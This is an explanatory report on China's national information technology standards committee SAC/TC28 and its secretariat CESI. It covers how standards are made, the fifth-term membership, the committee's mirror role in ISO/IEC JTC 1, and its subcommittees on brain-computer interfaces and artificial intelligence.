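# SAC/TC28: China's national information technology standards committee and its secretariat, the China Electronics Standardization Institute

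## What the committee is, where it came from and who sits on it

SAC/TC28, the National Information Technology Standardization Technical Committee, drafts most of China's national standards for information technology. SAC is the Standardization Administration of China, the authority that manages national standards. The committee dates from 1983 and covers subjects from character codes and data storage to cloud computing, biometrics and artificial intelligence. It also prepares China's positions in ISO/IEC JTC 1, the joint committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) that writes international standards in the same field. The China Electronics Standardization Institute (CESI), which belongs to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), runs TC28's daily work.

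TC28 is one of more than 1,330 national technical committees, which together have over 62,000 members, according to SESEC's *China Standardization* (2026). The European Commission, the European Free Trade Association and three European standards organisations finance the SESEC project (Seconded European Standardization Expert in China) to follow Chinese standards policy.

### A committee without legal personality

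A national technical committee plans, drafts and reviews standards within one field. SAC approves its creation, but it has no legal personality. This definition comes from *如何申报国家级 TC 委员*, the Shenzhen Administration for Market Regulation's guide for prospective members. Without legal personality, a committee cannot sign contracts or employ anyone in its own name, so another organisation has to supply its office and staff.

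A national committee needs at least 25 members. Each must work for a legal entity registered in China, have that employer's consent, and have at least five years' experience in the field. Candidates normally also need a senior professional title or a post of equal rank. Under the guide, producers, operators, users, consumers and representatives of the public interest should all have seats.

The *Administrative Measures for National Standards (2022)*, as SESEC translates the title, govern what the committee may do. The State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) issued them in September 2022, and they took effect on 1 March 2023. SAC's work is now done within SAMR, and the two jointly sign announcements of new standards. Under Article 8, SAC decides which voluntary national standards China will develop, and it numbers, approves and issues them. SAC is also formally responsible for drafting,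 public consultation and technical review, but it delegates these to the technical committee, along with re-examining each standard later and answering questions about its meaning.

MIIT administers TC28 and guides it jointly with SAC, according to SESEC's *Summary of China's SAC/TC28 Standards Week of 2026* (2026). SAC may authorise a ministry or an industry association to guide a committee when the committee applies for new projects and submits finished drafts. Che, Du and Pang (2024), writing from the China National Institute of Standardization in *Analysis of the National Standards Management System and Mechanism*, estimate that ministries and associations guide about two thirds of all national committees in this way. They say the purpose is to keep national standards in line with industrial policy and with the ministry's own standards.

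In practice SAC addresses the ministries first. When it launched 256 voluntary standards projects in June 2025, it sent the ministries a covering letter, *国家标准化管理委员会关于下达2025年第五批推荐性国家标准计划及相关标准外文版计划的通知* (2025), asking them to organise and supervise the committees and lead drafters concerned.

The committees also have their own rules, which SAMR's predecessor as quality regulator issued in October 2017. They took effect on 1 January 2018, according to SESEC's *Chinese Standards*; SESEC's *Standardisation law* dates the same rules to 2020, after a revision. SAC also grades committees on performance, in three classes. Under the scale in gov.cn's *2023年全国专业标准化技术委员会考核评估指标体系* (2023), a committee had to complete at least 90 percent of its projects and have no more than 3 percent of its submitted drafts sent back to reach the top class in 2023. For the lowest class, up to 20 percent of drafts could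 be sent back.

### Four kinds of document

The Standardization Law, the National People's Congress' *中华人民共和国标准化法* (2017), divides national standards into mandatory and voluntary standards and makes every sector standard voluntary. The 2022 rules add guidance documents for technology still developing. A prefix on the cover of each national document shows which of the three kinds it is.

| Document | Legal force | Who issues it |
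|---|---|---|
| GB | Mandatory: everyone concerned must comply | The State Council, or SAC with its authorisation |
| GB/T | Voluntary; the state encourages its use | SAC |
| GB/Z | Non-binding technical guidance | SAC |
| Sector standard | Voluntary, for one industry | The ministry responsible, such as MIIT |

GB/T standards are voluntary, but if a company marks a product as complying with one, market regulators can take samples and check the product against that standard, as Che and colleagues point out. Buyers and certification schemes can also put pressure on companies to comply.

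GB/Z documents are becoming more important too. In 2026 SAC highlighted two from TC28's field, one that grades the intelligence of AI devices such as phones and smart glasses, and one on how AI agents connect with each other. SESEC sees such documents as steps towards formal standards and possibly towards market access conditions, and advises foreign companies not to judge a Chinese document by its current class alone. This is a forecast, but the rules do reserve GB/Z documents for fields where a full standard would be premature.

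### From proposal to approval

Anyone may propose a voluntary national standard, including ministries, companies, associations and private citizens. The proposal can go straight to the technical committee, which considers whether the subject falls within its field, whether a standard is feasible, and how it would fit with existing laws and standards. If the committee wants to go ahead, all its members vote on the project, a step that Che and colleagues describe as compulsory. The ministry then reviews the application before it goes to SAC.

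SAC has a specialised review institution assess the application and shows the public the planned project, generally for at least 30 days. If SAC agrees, it issues a project plan. The committee generally has 18 months from that date to submit a finished draft for approval, and can extend this once by up to six months. Because of this deadline, Che and colleagues conclude that drafters should do much of the technical comparison and testing before they apply.

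Next the committee sets up a drafting group, which must be expert and broadly representative. The group writes the text and an explanatory document that sets out its evidence, compares the draft with international standards and accounts for serious objections. The draft then goes out for public comment, generally for at least 60 days, and directly to the committee's members at the same time. The drafters must give a reason for rejecting any comment.

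The committee has its greatest influence at the next stage, technical review. Members must now meet, in person or online, because SAMR abolished review by correspondence, which left no room for discussion. Members who helped write the draft still take part in the review and vote on it. The rules are stricter in fields that have no committee. There, an ad hoc group of at least 15 experts reviews the draft, its drafters may not take part, and approval requires three quarters in favour. Che and colleagues say the threshold is high because such a group reaches consensus more easily, which implies that the threshold in a standing committee is lower.

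The approved text goes back through the ministry to SAC, whose review institution examines it once more. This examination formally covers the scientific soundness of the content, but Che and colleagues describe it as concentrating on procedure, the form of the text and its fit with other documents. Their description is plausible given the number of standards involved. On 2 July 2026 SAMR and SAC approved 508 voluntary standards in a single announcement, SAMR's *关于批准发布《优质碳素结构钢热轧钢板和钢带》等508项推荐性国家标准和1项推荐性国家标准修改单的公告* (2026), and it is hard to see how an authority could re-examine the engineering of each text at that rate. SAC and MIIT therefore influence voluntary standards mainly through which projects start, while the committee and its drafters largely decide what the text contains.

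### Mandatory standards: the case of GB 18030

GB 18030, the standard for how computers encode Chinese characters, is central to TC28's field. Because it is mandatory, most of the formal power over it lies outside the committee.

Under the 2022 rules, TC28 could not apply for a revision of GB 18030, because only a ministry can apply for a mandatory project. In this field the ministry is MIIT, which would also be responsible for the drafting, consultation and technical review. MIIT could entrust the drafting and review to TC28, but Che and colleagues think a committee that accepts such a task is giving technical advice, not exercising delegated law-making power. They connect this with the World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade, since a Chinese mandatory standard is in effect a technical regulation, which central government bodies make.

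SAC would decide whether the project starts, and would later number and issue the text with the State Council's authorisation. It would also notify the World Trade Organization if the text departed from international standards and had a significant effect on trade. The timetable is longer than for a voluntary standard, at 24 months with a possible extension of 12.

TC28 has no role in enforcing GB 18030 once the standard takes effect. MIIT organises its implementation, while market regulators and other responsible departments at county level and above carry out inspections and can make random checks on whether companies comply.

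The same procedure now covers artificial intelligence. In 2026 SAC launched 29 projects for mandatory national standards, including one on basic security requirements for AI agent applications. It announced them in *国家标准委关于下达《智能体应用安全基本要求》等29项强制性国家标准计划和相关标准外文版计划的通知* (2026), a notice addressed to the ministries as well as the technical committees.

### Origins

SESEC's *Report on the SAC/TC28 Plenary Meeting 2025* (2025) dates TC28's founding to 1983, which makes the committee older than nearly all the institutions now around it. ISO and IEC created JTC 1 in 1987. China had no Standardization Law until December 1988, and the first rules on national standards under that law followed in 1990. SAC was established in 2001, MIIT in 2008 and SAMR in 2018.

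The committee therefore began work in a planned economy, and later reforms produced its present mandate. Che and colleagues write that the 2022 rules dropped many of the planned-economy measures in the 1990 version. The committee continued to operate over the same four decades, although the bodies above it changed repeatedly.

The committee's fifth term began in May 2026. If the count starts in 1983, the first four terms lasted almost eleven years on average. The whole membership has rarely been renewed, so the choice of members in 2026 matters more.

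### The fifth term

The new committee held its first plenary meeting in Beijing on 29 May 2026, according to SESEC's *SAC/TC 28 Announces New Term at 2026 First Standards Week* (2026). SAMR had approved 114 members, and CESI kept the secretariat. The chair is Xiong Jijun, a vice minister of MIIT.

Deng Zhiyong, the administrator of SAC, set out priorities for the term. Deng asked for stronger standards on AI, cloud computing and the governance of harmful content, and for research ahead of formal standardization in AI, brain-computer interfaces and model testing. Deng also wanted China to lead international standards in AI and distributed systems, and to seek mutual recognition of standards with the European Union and countries in the Belt and Road, China's overseas infrastructure programme.

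Xiong's list overlapped with this but stayed closer to industry. It included research on brain-inspired intelligence and advanced computing, and using experience from applying standards to revise them. Xiong also wanted companies to lead the writing of key standards, which would address a known weakness. In an analysis that SESEC presented in April 2026, Li Aixian, a former vice president of the China National Institute of Standardization, found that leading firms played only a limited part in national information technology standards. Li also cited a survey of 1,533 listed "Little Giants", specialised smaller companies that the state promotes, which found that more than half had never taken part in setting a national standard.

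SESEC's *Composition Plan of the 5th National Technical Committee on Information Technology Standardization* lists all 114 members. They break down by employer as follows.

| Employer | Members | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 56 | 49% |
| Civilian universities | 20 | 18% |
| Armed forces, Central Military Commission and armed police | 13 | 11% |
| Research and support institutes, including CESI | 11 | 10% |
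| Government departments | 8 | 7% |
| Centres and institutes attached to ministries and state agencies | 6 | 5% |

Companies are the largest group but fall two seats short of a majority. About twenty of them come from banking, energy, mining, logistics and telecommunications, and buy and run information technology on a very large scale. Nearly all of these are state-owned, such as the Industrial and Commercial Bank of China, Sinopec and China Mobile. Most of the other companies supply information technology. They include Huawei, Alibaba Cloud, Tencent and Baidu, the memory-chip makers Yangtze Memory and CXMT, the processor designers Phytium and Hygon, and the operating-system developers Kylin and UnionTech. Companies developing Chinese replacements for foreign chips and basic software are therefore well represented among the members who will vote on the relevant standards.

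The leadership looks quite different from the membership. No company or university holds the chair or any of the five vice chairs. MIIT supplies the chair and three vice chairs. The other two come from the Equipment Development Department of the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, and the State Administration of Science, Technology and Industry for National Defence. The secretary-general, Liu Xiangang, is a vice president of CESI.

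The sources disagree about the vice chairs. SESEC's account of the plenary lists Liu Hongsheng, head of SAC's Standards Technology Management Department, as a vice chair, but Liu is not on the 114-person roster. The only member from the market regulator on the roster is Su Zhongmin of SAMR, an ordinary member. The roster already fills all 114 approved seats, so adding Liu as a sixth vice chair would bring the total to 115. Either SESEC gave Liu the wrong title or the published list is incomplete. The difference matters because the roster shows no one from SAC in the committee's leadership, even though the committee carries SAC's name.

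Of the 13 military members, two are from the Central Military Commission, ten from the People's Liberation Army and one from the armed police. Three work in equipment departments, three at the Academy of Military Sciences, four at military universities and schools, and three in units listed only by number. These affiliations suggest a focus on procurement, research and training more than operations, though this is uncertain without knowing what the numbered units do. The list includes no consumer organisation, despite the principle that consumers should be represented.

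Only two members, Zhang Dajiang of AMD and Xu Yixian of Microsoft, work for the Chinese subsidiaries of foreign technology companies. The formal position of such companies has improved since 2008, when SAC announced that foreign enterprises could send observers. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI, 2008) warned that in Chinese documents of this type, anything not explicitly permitted is usually prohibited, and that some committee leaders applied the observer clause even to subsidiaries registered in China. By 2016, SAC was promising foreign-invested, state-owned and private Chinese companies the same opportunities to join, according to ANSI's *SAC Announces Draft Methods for the Administration of National Technical Committees* (2016).

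Foreign-invested enterprises held 3,333 seats across all national committees at the end of June 2025, or 5.4 percent of the total, down from 3,517, or 6.0 percent, at the end of 2023, according to SAC figures in SESEC's *Participation Statistics of Foreign Invested Enterprises in China's National Standardization Committees* (2025). Foreign companies hold two seats on TC28, or 1.8 percent; at the national average they would hold six. The comparison is rough, because "foreign-invested" is a legal category that can also include joint ventures and Chinese brands with a holding company abroad. Still, foreign companies have few votes on TC28 given how much of the world's information technology they supply. They can also comment on drafts, propose projects and join drafting groups.

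### How much it has produced

The committee published 1,631 national standards between its founding and July 2025, according to SESEC's report on that year's plenary. China has a little over 50,000 national standards, an average of fewer than 40 per technical committee. TC28's total is exceptional, but it covers everything the committee has ever published and will include standards that SAC has since replaced or withdrawn.

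TC28's recent output is uncertain because the SESEC report gives two totals for the previous five years. Its overview counts 338 national and sector standards, but a few pages later it lists 392 national and 14 sector standards, or 406 in total. The report also puts TC28's share at 23 percent of the 1,631 standards released, which matches neither count, since 338 would be 21 percent and 406 would be 25 percent. These figures support only a rough range of 70 to 80 standards a year. Another 198 national and 41 sector standards were in preparation at the time, many of them in artificial intelligence, cloud computing and the Internet of Things.

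## How the committee represents China in ISO/IEC JTC 1

TC28 is China's mirror committee for most of JTC 1. A mirror committee follows an international committee, prepares its country's position on drafts and proposals, and puts forward national experts. The seat and vote belong to the national member body, which for China is SAC. SAC is China's member even where TC28 is not the mirror committee, as the member list of ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 32 (data management) shows. China joined IEC in 1957 and ISO in 1978, according to SESEC's *Participation in ISO*.

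Other countries divide the work in much the same way. According to AAMI's *Functions and Responsibilities*, a US expert group for medical instruments decides the country's position on a draft, approves proposals and chooses the delegates, and ANSI submits the results to ISO.

China also designates a domestic technical counterpart for each ISO or IEC body, the organisation formally responsible for following that body's work. The counterparts on an official list, *ISO 技术机构国内技术对口单位名单*, are institutes and companies, such as a bearing research institute in Luoyang for an ISO subcommittee on testing rolling bearings. This makes sense because a technical committee has no legal personality. When JTC 1 set up a subcommittee on brain-computer interfaces, CESI applied to be the Chinese counterpart, and SAC asked for public comments on the application in June 2022, as SESEC reported. It is therefore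 slightly imprecise to say that TC28 mirrors JTC 1, since TC28 provides the experts and the forum but SAC may assign the formal duty to CESI.

SAC assigns these roles one body at a time. About 870 ISO and IEC committees have a Chinese mirror body and about 60 do not, according to SESEC's *China in International Standardization*.

### What JTC 1 is

In 1960 ISO created ISO/TC 97, a committee for computers and information processing, and ANSI accepted its secretariat. In 1987 ISO and IEC merged it with an IEC committee, TC 83, to form JTC 1, their first joint technical committee. They wanted to avoid duplicating each other's work and to make sure their standards fitted together. JTC 1 was to write "base standards" that committees for banking, transport and other industries could build on. According to JTC 1's own history, its successes include the MPEG video formats, smart cards and character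 sets. In 2025 it had 24 subcommittees, 49 participating members (which are expected to vote) and 58 observers. ANSI still holds the secretariat, according to ISO.

### How a proposal becomes a ballot

The vocabulary standard for brain-computer interfaces, ISO/IEC 8663, began as a Chinese proposal and went through the whole process.

A Chinese proposal needs domestic approval before it goes to ISO or IEC. SAC/TC265, another national technical committee, keeps a set of SAC's forms on its website, most posted in 2017. They include an approval form for new ISO and IEC projects, an application form for experts who want to join an international working group, a registration form for meetings, and a form for counterparts to report on their work. SAC can therefore stop a Chinese proposal before any other country sees it, and it controls who takes part on China's behalf.

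JTC 1 approved the vocabulary project in 2021 and gave it to the new subcommittee, JTC 1/SC 43. The subcommittee prepared a committee draft, collected comments and revised the text. On 13 September 2024, it circulated the revised text for a vote, with a deadline of 6 December (ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 43, 2024).

During a ballot, the draft goes to the member bodies, and each country's mirror committee works out a response. TC265's collection has separate templates for comments in Chinese and in English, and forms for votes on new projects and replies on drafts. The separate comment templates suggest that Chinese experts discuss a text in their own language before the counterpart prepares an English response. SAC then casts the vote. By the time of the vocabulary ballot, TC28 had its own subcommittee on brain-computer interfaces to do the technical work. The standard, ISO/IEC's *Information technology*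 (2025), came out in September 2025, about four years after JTC 1 approved the project.

Rules in force since 1 June 2025 tie this international work more closely to national standards. According to SESEC's *Translation of China's Administrative Measures for the Adoption of International Standards* (2025), a counterpart must follow the progress of international standards and inform the national technical committee and other bodies concerned within 30 days of the end of any drafting stage. CESI applied to be the counterpart for brain-computer interfaces and also runs TC28's secretariat, so it would mostly be notifying its own staff.

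### Where the mirror ends

TC28 mirrors JTC 1 except for two subcommittees, SC 27 on information security and SC 32 on data management, according to SESEC's account of the July 2025 plenary. That nominally leaves it 22 of the 24 subcommittees. Cybersecurity has its own national committee, TC260. The division of responsibility for data is less clear because SAC changed it recently.

On 24 May 2024 SAC announced a National Data Standardization Technical Committee. SESEC reported that it would mirror SC 32 and two smaller groups: the JTC 1 working group on smart cities (WG 11) and the data group of SC 42, the JTC 1 subcommittee on artificial intelligence. TC28 therefore lost part of its role as mirror committee in two fields and kept the rest. In artificial intelligence, for example, the new committee took over international work on the data used to train and test AI systems.

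TC28's own reporting barely reflects the change. Its July 2025 work report still presented the smart cities group as one of its main international achievements and said CESI experts held the post of secretary. It also said TC28 was promoting JTC 4, a new joint ISO/IEC committee on smart cities. In December 2025, TC28's artificial intelligence subcommittee likewise listed the convenor of the JTC 1/SC 42 data group among its own experts, according to SESEC's *Report on the Second Standards Week of SAC/TC28/SC42* (2025).

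These claims do not necessarily conflict with the 2024 announcement. An expert can keep an international post when the national mirror committee changes, and TC28 may be counting work from before the transfer. The more practical explanation is that CESI also holds the secretariat of the data committee. The authority above it changed, because MIIT guides TC28 and the National Data Bureau guides the new committee. CESI may therefore be preparing Chinese positions on closely related subjects for two different parts of government. SESEC noted at the time that the new committee had not yet explained how it would coordinate with existing ones.

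JTC 1 has kept its own smart cities group, although JTC 4 now covers the subject too. SESEC's *China Hosted Second Plenary Meeting of ISO/IEC JTC1 in 2025* reports that China promoted a formal liaison between the two committees at the JTC 1 plenary it hosted in November 2025, and that a Chinese expert became the liaison representative. The meeting also approved a Chinese-led revision of ISO/IEC 30145-3, a smart city framework, according to SESEC. TC28 also cites as an achievement the JTC 1 working group on quantum information, which was set up in 2020 with a convenor from CESI, but ISO's 2026 list of JTC 1 groups no longer includes it. Quantum technologies now have their own joint committee, JTC 3.

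### Brain-computer interfaces: the international committee came first

China was active in international work on brain-computer interfaces before TC28 had a subcommittee for the subject, although the word "mirror" suggests that the national committee follows the international one.

JTC 1 had an advisory group on the technology, and the November 2021 plenary agreed to turn it into a subcommittee. ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2026) dates the formal start of SC 43 to March 2022. China has held the secretariat from the beginning, with Yuntao Yu as chair and Bing Cui as committee manager. Yu's term runs to the end of 2027, according to ISO. TC28 created its matching subcommittee, TC28/SC43, in December 2023, 21 months after the international one.

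CESI had applied in 2022 to act as China's mirror body, so China had one for part of the time before the wider domestic structure was in place. TC28/SC43 now has six working groups and has started three voluntary national standards, on reference architecture, data formats and the decoding of brain responses to visual signals. JTC 1/SC 43 is also working on a reference framework and data structures, so Chinese experts can develop related texts at both the national and international levels.

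The SC 43 secretariat also mattered to China because it gave the country a subcommittee to run, in a field where few international standards existed. According to SESEC's figures, in November 2021 China took part in all 22 of JTC 1's subcommittees but ran none. It was a participating member of more ISO committees than any other country but ranked sixth by number of secretariats. SESEC points out that participation does not by itself bring influence and that countries often judge their weight by the secretariats they hold.

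In June 2022 SC 43 had only three participating members, China, the United Kingdom and Belgium. By March 2025 it had 13, including the United States, Japan, Germany and India, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 43's *SC 43 Business Plan 2025* (2025). The German standards body, DIN, and its British counterpart, BSI (in *BCT/1*), both list national committees that follow the work. But only seven participating members attended the September 2025 plenary in New Delhi, compared with ten at the first plenary three years earlier. With so few active countries, the work of the chair, the secretariat and the project leaders matters more, even in a committee that describes itself as a neutral platform.

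SC 43's remit excludes standards for human implants and medical applications, although health care makes up most of the current market. China's lead is in the underlying information technology, such as vocabulary, architecture and data formats. In July 2025, TC28 counted nine Chinese-led international projects in the field, but five were still in preliminary research.

### What China's JTC 1 figures measure

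TC28's work report, as SESEC summarises it, gives figures for China's activity across JTC 1.

| Measure | 2016–2020 | Since 2021, as reported in July 2025 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| International standards led by China | 32 | 69 | 116% |
| New projects proposed by China | 36 | 57 | 58% |

China had led 125 JTC 1 standards by July 2025, so only 24 date from before 2016. Chinese experts held 34 leadership posts. More than 1,000 Chinese experts were registered, and China was one of only six countries with experts in every JTC 1 working group. TC28 reported shortly before the later period ended, so the table slightly understates the growth.

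The growth started from a low base. ANSI's *ISO/IEC Joint Technical Committee (JTC) 1, Information Technology* reported several years ago that JTC 1 had produced over 3,200 standards. The 125 Chinese-led standards are less than 4 percent of even that older total. JTC 1 is also a small part of China's wider effort, accounting for 57, or about 3 percent, of the 1,740 Chinese proposals to ISO and IEC that SAMR counted from 2021 to 2025.

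Some of the 69 standards cover cybersecurity and data management, the fields of the two JTC 1 subcommittees that TC28 does not mirror. The total is therefore a better measure of China's activity in JTC 1 than of TC28's.

Counting standards also gives each one the same weight, whether it is a vocabulary or a widely used video format. The count does not show whether Chinese experts wrote most of a text or mainly managed the project, how much other countries changed it, or whether anyone outside China uses it. The number of registered experts has similar limits, because an expert who rarely attends meetings counts as much as one who edits a draft.

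Publishing a standard through JTC 1 does not guarantee its adoption. JTC 1's most ambitious early project was Open Systems Interconnection, a set of standards for linking computer networks. Governments, large customers and manufacturers supported it, but the internet made most of it obsolete. According to JTC 1's own history, only a few useful remnants survived.

Individual standards provide better evidence of technical influence than registrations or proposals do. According to TC28's report, JTC 1's standards on low-code software development and on DevOps, the practice of combining software development with its operation, began as Chinese national standards. Their origin does not show how widely companies outside China have adopted them.

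### Following international work without copying it

A mirror committee is well placed to help adopt international standards as Chinese ones, and Chinese rules encourage such adoption. The 2025 measures recognise two degrees of adoption. An identical adoption keeps the technical content and structure of the original, with only editorial changes. A modified adoption may depart from the original if it retains most of the content and the important clauses, and it must identify and explain the differences. The rules favour identical adoption but allow changes for reasons including safety, national security, climate and technical problems.

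SAC gives priority to projects that adopt international standards. A committee adopting a published international standard has 12 months to submit its draft, compared with 18 for other voluntary standards. According to SESEC's *Translation of Understand China's Administrative Measures for the Adoption of International Standards* (2025), the adopted standard can be issued as a GB, GB/T or GB/Z document. TC28 does not always adopt the international standard. Its 2024 reference architecture for cloud computing, for example, is officially "not equivalent" to the corresponding ISO/IEC standard.

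A proposal on the risks of generative AI shows how far national and international work can diverge even when the same people do both. China leads the JTC 1/SC 42 project developing guidance on these risks, ISO/IEC TS 25568. In December 2025, experts from Alibaba Cloud proposed a Chinese national standard on the same topic to the TC28/SC42 working group on trustworthy AI. The main drafters of the Chinese standard were also contributing to the international document and based their draft on its framework.

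They did not plan to adopt it, however. An Alibaba Cloud expert told the meeting that the technical specifications in the ISO text were unlikely to apply directly in China. The drafters expected to change so much that the result would not qualify even as a modified adoption. Most of the Chinese experts present welcomed the proposal, and many wanted to publish it before the international guidance was finished, hoping to set early rules for the domestic industry and gain a first-mover advantage.

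The 2025 measures encourage committees that intend to adopt an unfinished international standard to develop the national standard at the same time. Here the experts wanted to develop the two in parallel without adopting the international one. Complying with the ISO guidance might then not be enough for a foreign company in China, even though Chinese experts had led the work on it. A modified adoption has to list its differences from the international standard, but without one the company would have to rely on the more general comparison in the explanatory document.

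This was one proposal at one meeting, reported by a European observer, and the text could change before publication. But it suggests that Chinese participants see international and national standards as serving different purposes. An international text has to be acceptable to many countries, while TC28/SC42 can write national standards for Chinese law and companies.

### Contribution or state-directed influence

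Chinese officials present the country's international standards work as a contribution based on practical experience. In September 2025 SAMR invited organisations to propose ISO projects for 2026, with the stated aim of using China's standardization experience to support innovation and greater openness, according to SESEC's *China Launches Call for 2026 ISO Standard Projects*. Jo Cops, the president of IEC, told China Daily that China was making "excellent contributions" to IEC's governance and technical work.

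Foreign concern is mostly about the state's role in choosing what China proposes and why. SESEC, which writes for European companies and standards bodies, finds that many Chinese policy documents aim to support companies in leading international standards and to promote the "export" of Chinese ones. TC28's own plans include stronger agenda-setting and a commitment to "compete for international leadership". Elsewhere in China's standards system, a speaker in June 2026 urged the working group on digital product passports to assert the country's position in international standard-setting, as SESEC's *GS1 China as the Chinese Mirror Committee for ISO/IEC JTC5* reports.

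The two accounts are closer than they first appear. In *Research on China's International Standards Development in the Context of International Standardization*, Lu (2025), of a provincial standards institute in Hubei, writes that competition in trade has moved from products to standards, which countries use to build advantages, constrain rivals and win markets. Lu sees the European Union, the United States and Japan as ahead and China as a latecomer. This view counters the charge that China's behaviour is unusual, since the leading countries already do the same, but it also implies that the behaviour is strategic.

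American experts also need national approval for their proposals, which they submit through ANSI. But ANSI is a private organisation, whereas SAC is a government authority, and a vice minister chairs the Chinese mirror committee. The Chinese state can therefore coordinate its country's proposals with industrial policy more directly than the US government can.

China cannot decide the outcome alone, because it has one vote in JTC 1, where the number of participating members rose from 35 in 2021 to 49 in 2025. Its influence depends more on supplying drafts, editors and officers in areas where other countries send few people, such as brain-computer interfaces. Companies and governments that worry about this influence can send their own experts.

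## How the subcommittees are organised, and the one for artificial intelligence

TC28 does most of its technical work in groups smaller than the full committee. According to SESEC, it had 20 subcommittees, 24 working groups and 4 research groups in July 2025, and more than 2,000 organisations belonged to them. Most of these organisations have no representative among the full committee's 114 members, so they have to influence draft standards through the smaller groups.

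### Subcommittees, working groups and research groups

A subcommittee resembles a small national committee, with a defined field, its own members and a secretariat, and SAC must approve it. In August 2019, SAC announced the approval of 14 new committees, including TC28/SC41 on the Internet of Things, with CESI as its secretariat (SESEC, 2019).

The members of the parent committee also vote on new subcommittees. In May 2026, according to the meeting's minutes, the members of the national committee on surface chemical analysis unanimously approved one on scanning probe microscopy. The application named the chair, three vice chairs, the secretary-general and the institute that would run the secretariat, so the members approved the subcommittee's leadership and its field in the same vote.

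TC28 also sets up its own working groups, which cover narrower subjects than subcommittees do. The working group on quantum information, TC28/WG34, dates from October 2023. By July 2025 it had 34 member institutions, 58 registered experts and 16 approved projects for sector standards. Subcommittees have their own working groups too, and the subcommittee for information technology services has nine.

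SAC also uses the term "working group" for bodies outside any technical committee. One of these, SAC/SWG 29, works on putting standards into digital form. After three years, such a group can become a full committee if the responsible central government department agrees, according to SESEC's *CNIS Call for Standards Digitalization Expert to Join National Technical Committee*.

Research groups explore subjects that may need standards later. TC28's group on the metaverse began in May 2022 by outlining the standards the field would need. It has since produced one national standard, which sets out a reference architecture, and started work on another. So a research group can do much the same work as a working group, but in a less settled field.

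SESEC reported that TC28 added two working groups at its plenary in May 2026, WG40 on bio-digital convergence (the combination of biological and digital systems) and WG41 on embodied intelligence (AI in robots and other machines that act in the physical world). That makes 26 working groups if no other group has closed since July 2025. The group numbers go well above 26, probably because older groups have closed or become subcommittees.

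### How the numbers correspond to JTC 1

TC28 often gives a subcommittee the same number as its counterpart in JTC 1, though not always.

| Subject in TC28 | TC28 body | JTC 1 body |
|---|---|---|
| Software and systems engineering | SC7 | SC 7 |
| Cloud computing | SC38 | SC 38 |
| Internet of Things | SC41 | SC 41 |
| Artificial intelligence | SC42 | SC 42 |
| Brain-computer interfaces | SC43 | SC 43 |
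| Computing technology | SC28 | SC 28, for office equipment |
| Quantum information | WG34 | WG 14, set up in 2020 |

A Chinese subcommittee may cover a wider field than the international subcommittee with the same number. TC28/SC28, for example, covers whole computers and their components as well as peripherals, while its international namesake covers printers, copiers and similar equipment. According to SESEC, TC28/SC28's experts met in June 2026 to discuss CLink, a set of protocols for high-speed connections between processors. Participants included Huawei, ZTE and the chip designer Moore Threads.

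### The subcommittee for artificial intelligence

TC28 created TC28/SC42 in April 2020 as the counterpart of JTC 1/SC 42, with CESI as its secretariat. Until then, TC28 had divided AI work among several bodies (Zhao, 2020). The user interface subcommittee handled speech and gesture, another handled biometrics, and working groups on big data and cloud computing also contributed. TC28/SC42's remit includes basic concepts, technology, risk management, trustworthiness, governance, products and applications.

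The artificial intelligence subcommittee started with four projects, on terminology, knowledge graphs (structured collections of facts and the links between them), the compression of neural networks, and computing resources for AI platforms. The standards on knowledge graphs and computing resources came out in 2022.

By July 2025 the subcommittee had 62 expert members and 602 member companies, according to SESEC's *Report on SAC/SC42 Plenary Meeting 2025* (2025). It had 27 working groups. Twelve of these were formed in 2024, ten of them for particular industries. SESEC's *SAC/TC28/SC42 AI Standards Week in 2025* mentions only 17 working groups at the same plenary, possibly because it leaves out the ten new industry groups.

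The totals do not reflect the disagreements in these groups' meetings. In July 2025, experts on computing infrastructure disagreed about the names of standards and about which technical specifications to include. Experts in the embodied intelligence group still had questions about the scope and definitions of most drafts. TC28/SC42 had the embodied intelligence group before TC28 created WG41, and it is unclear whether WG41 will replace that group or work alongside it.

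TC28/SC42 also works with a coordinating body, the National Artificial Intelligence Standardization General Group, which dates from 2018 and grew out of the State Council's 2017 plan for AI. The General Group plans the national system of AI standards and arranges how general standards should feed into industry-specific ones. It also assigns technical content to the relevant committees, so it can influence which committee writes a standard before drafting begins. The president of CESI, which runs TC28/SC42's secretariat, presented the General Group's work report in July 2025, so CESI also has a prominent role in the General Group.

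### The 2024 guidelines and the planned portfolio

The main document guiding TC28/SC42 is a set of national guidelines that MIIT and SAC issued in June 2024 with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the internet, and the National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency. CSET's English translation is titled *Guidelines for the Construction of a Comprehensive Standardization System* (2025).

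The guidelines sort AI standards into seven parts:

- basic concepts, such as terminology and reference architectures
- supporting resources, including data, chips and computing centres
- key technologies, such as large models and AI agents
- products and services
- manufacturing
- other industries, such as health care and finance
- safety and governance

They also set targets for 2026. China was to write more than 50 new national and sector standards, involve over 1,000 companies in promoting and applying standards, and take part in at least 20 international ones. The first target was modest. By June 2026 SAC counted more than 40 national AI standards issued since the start of 2025, not including sector standards, according to 钛媒体's *2025年至今中国已经研制发布40余项人工智能国家标准*. The international target required only taking part in projects, which is much easier than leading them.

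Under these guidelines, TC28/SC42 and the General Group keep a list of standards for the national AI system. The list has grown quickly, according to SESEC.

| | July 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| National standards | 83 | 136 |
| Sector standards | 197 | 208 |
| Total | 280 | 344 |

Many of these standards are planned and do not exist yet. The General Group's July 2025 report lists 197 sector standards, of which 25 were published, 127 were in development and 45 were in preliminary research. It lists only 27 published national standards. SESEC's report on that month's plenary describes all 83 national standards as published, but 83 is probably the planned total. Most of the growth in the second half of 2025 came from national standards, which rose by 53, while sector standards rose by 11.

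### Large models and risk management

TC28/SC42's working group on models and algorithms developed GB/T 45288, a series of standards on large AI models. Part 1 contains general requirements, Part 2 sets out metrics and methods for testing a model, and Part 3 grades the maturity of the services that a supplier builds around it. The guidelines list the same three topics among the standards that large models need. The first three parts came out within about a year of the guidelines, so the guidelines may partly have recorded work already under way.

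The series offers a common way to measure a model's performance, safety and service. It supports two sets of binding rules for companies, one on synthetic online content and one on generative AI services. Siemens was the only foreign company that helped develop Parts 1 and 2. SESEC dates the publication of all three parts to 29 December 2025, but its July report already lists them as published, so the December date is probably wrong. Further parts on computer vision and on models that handle several types of data are in development.

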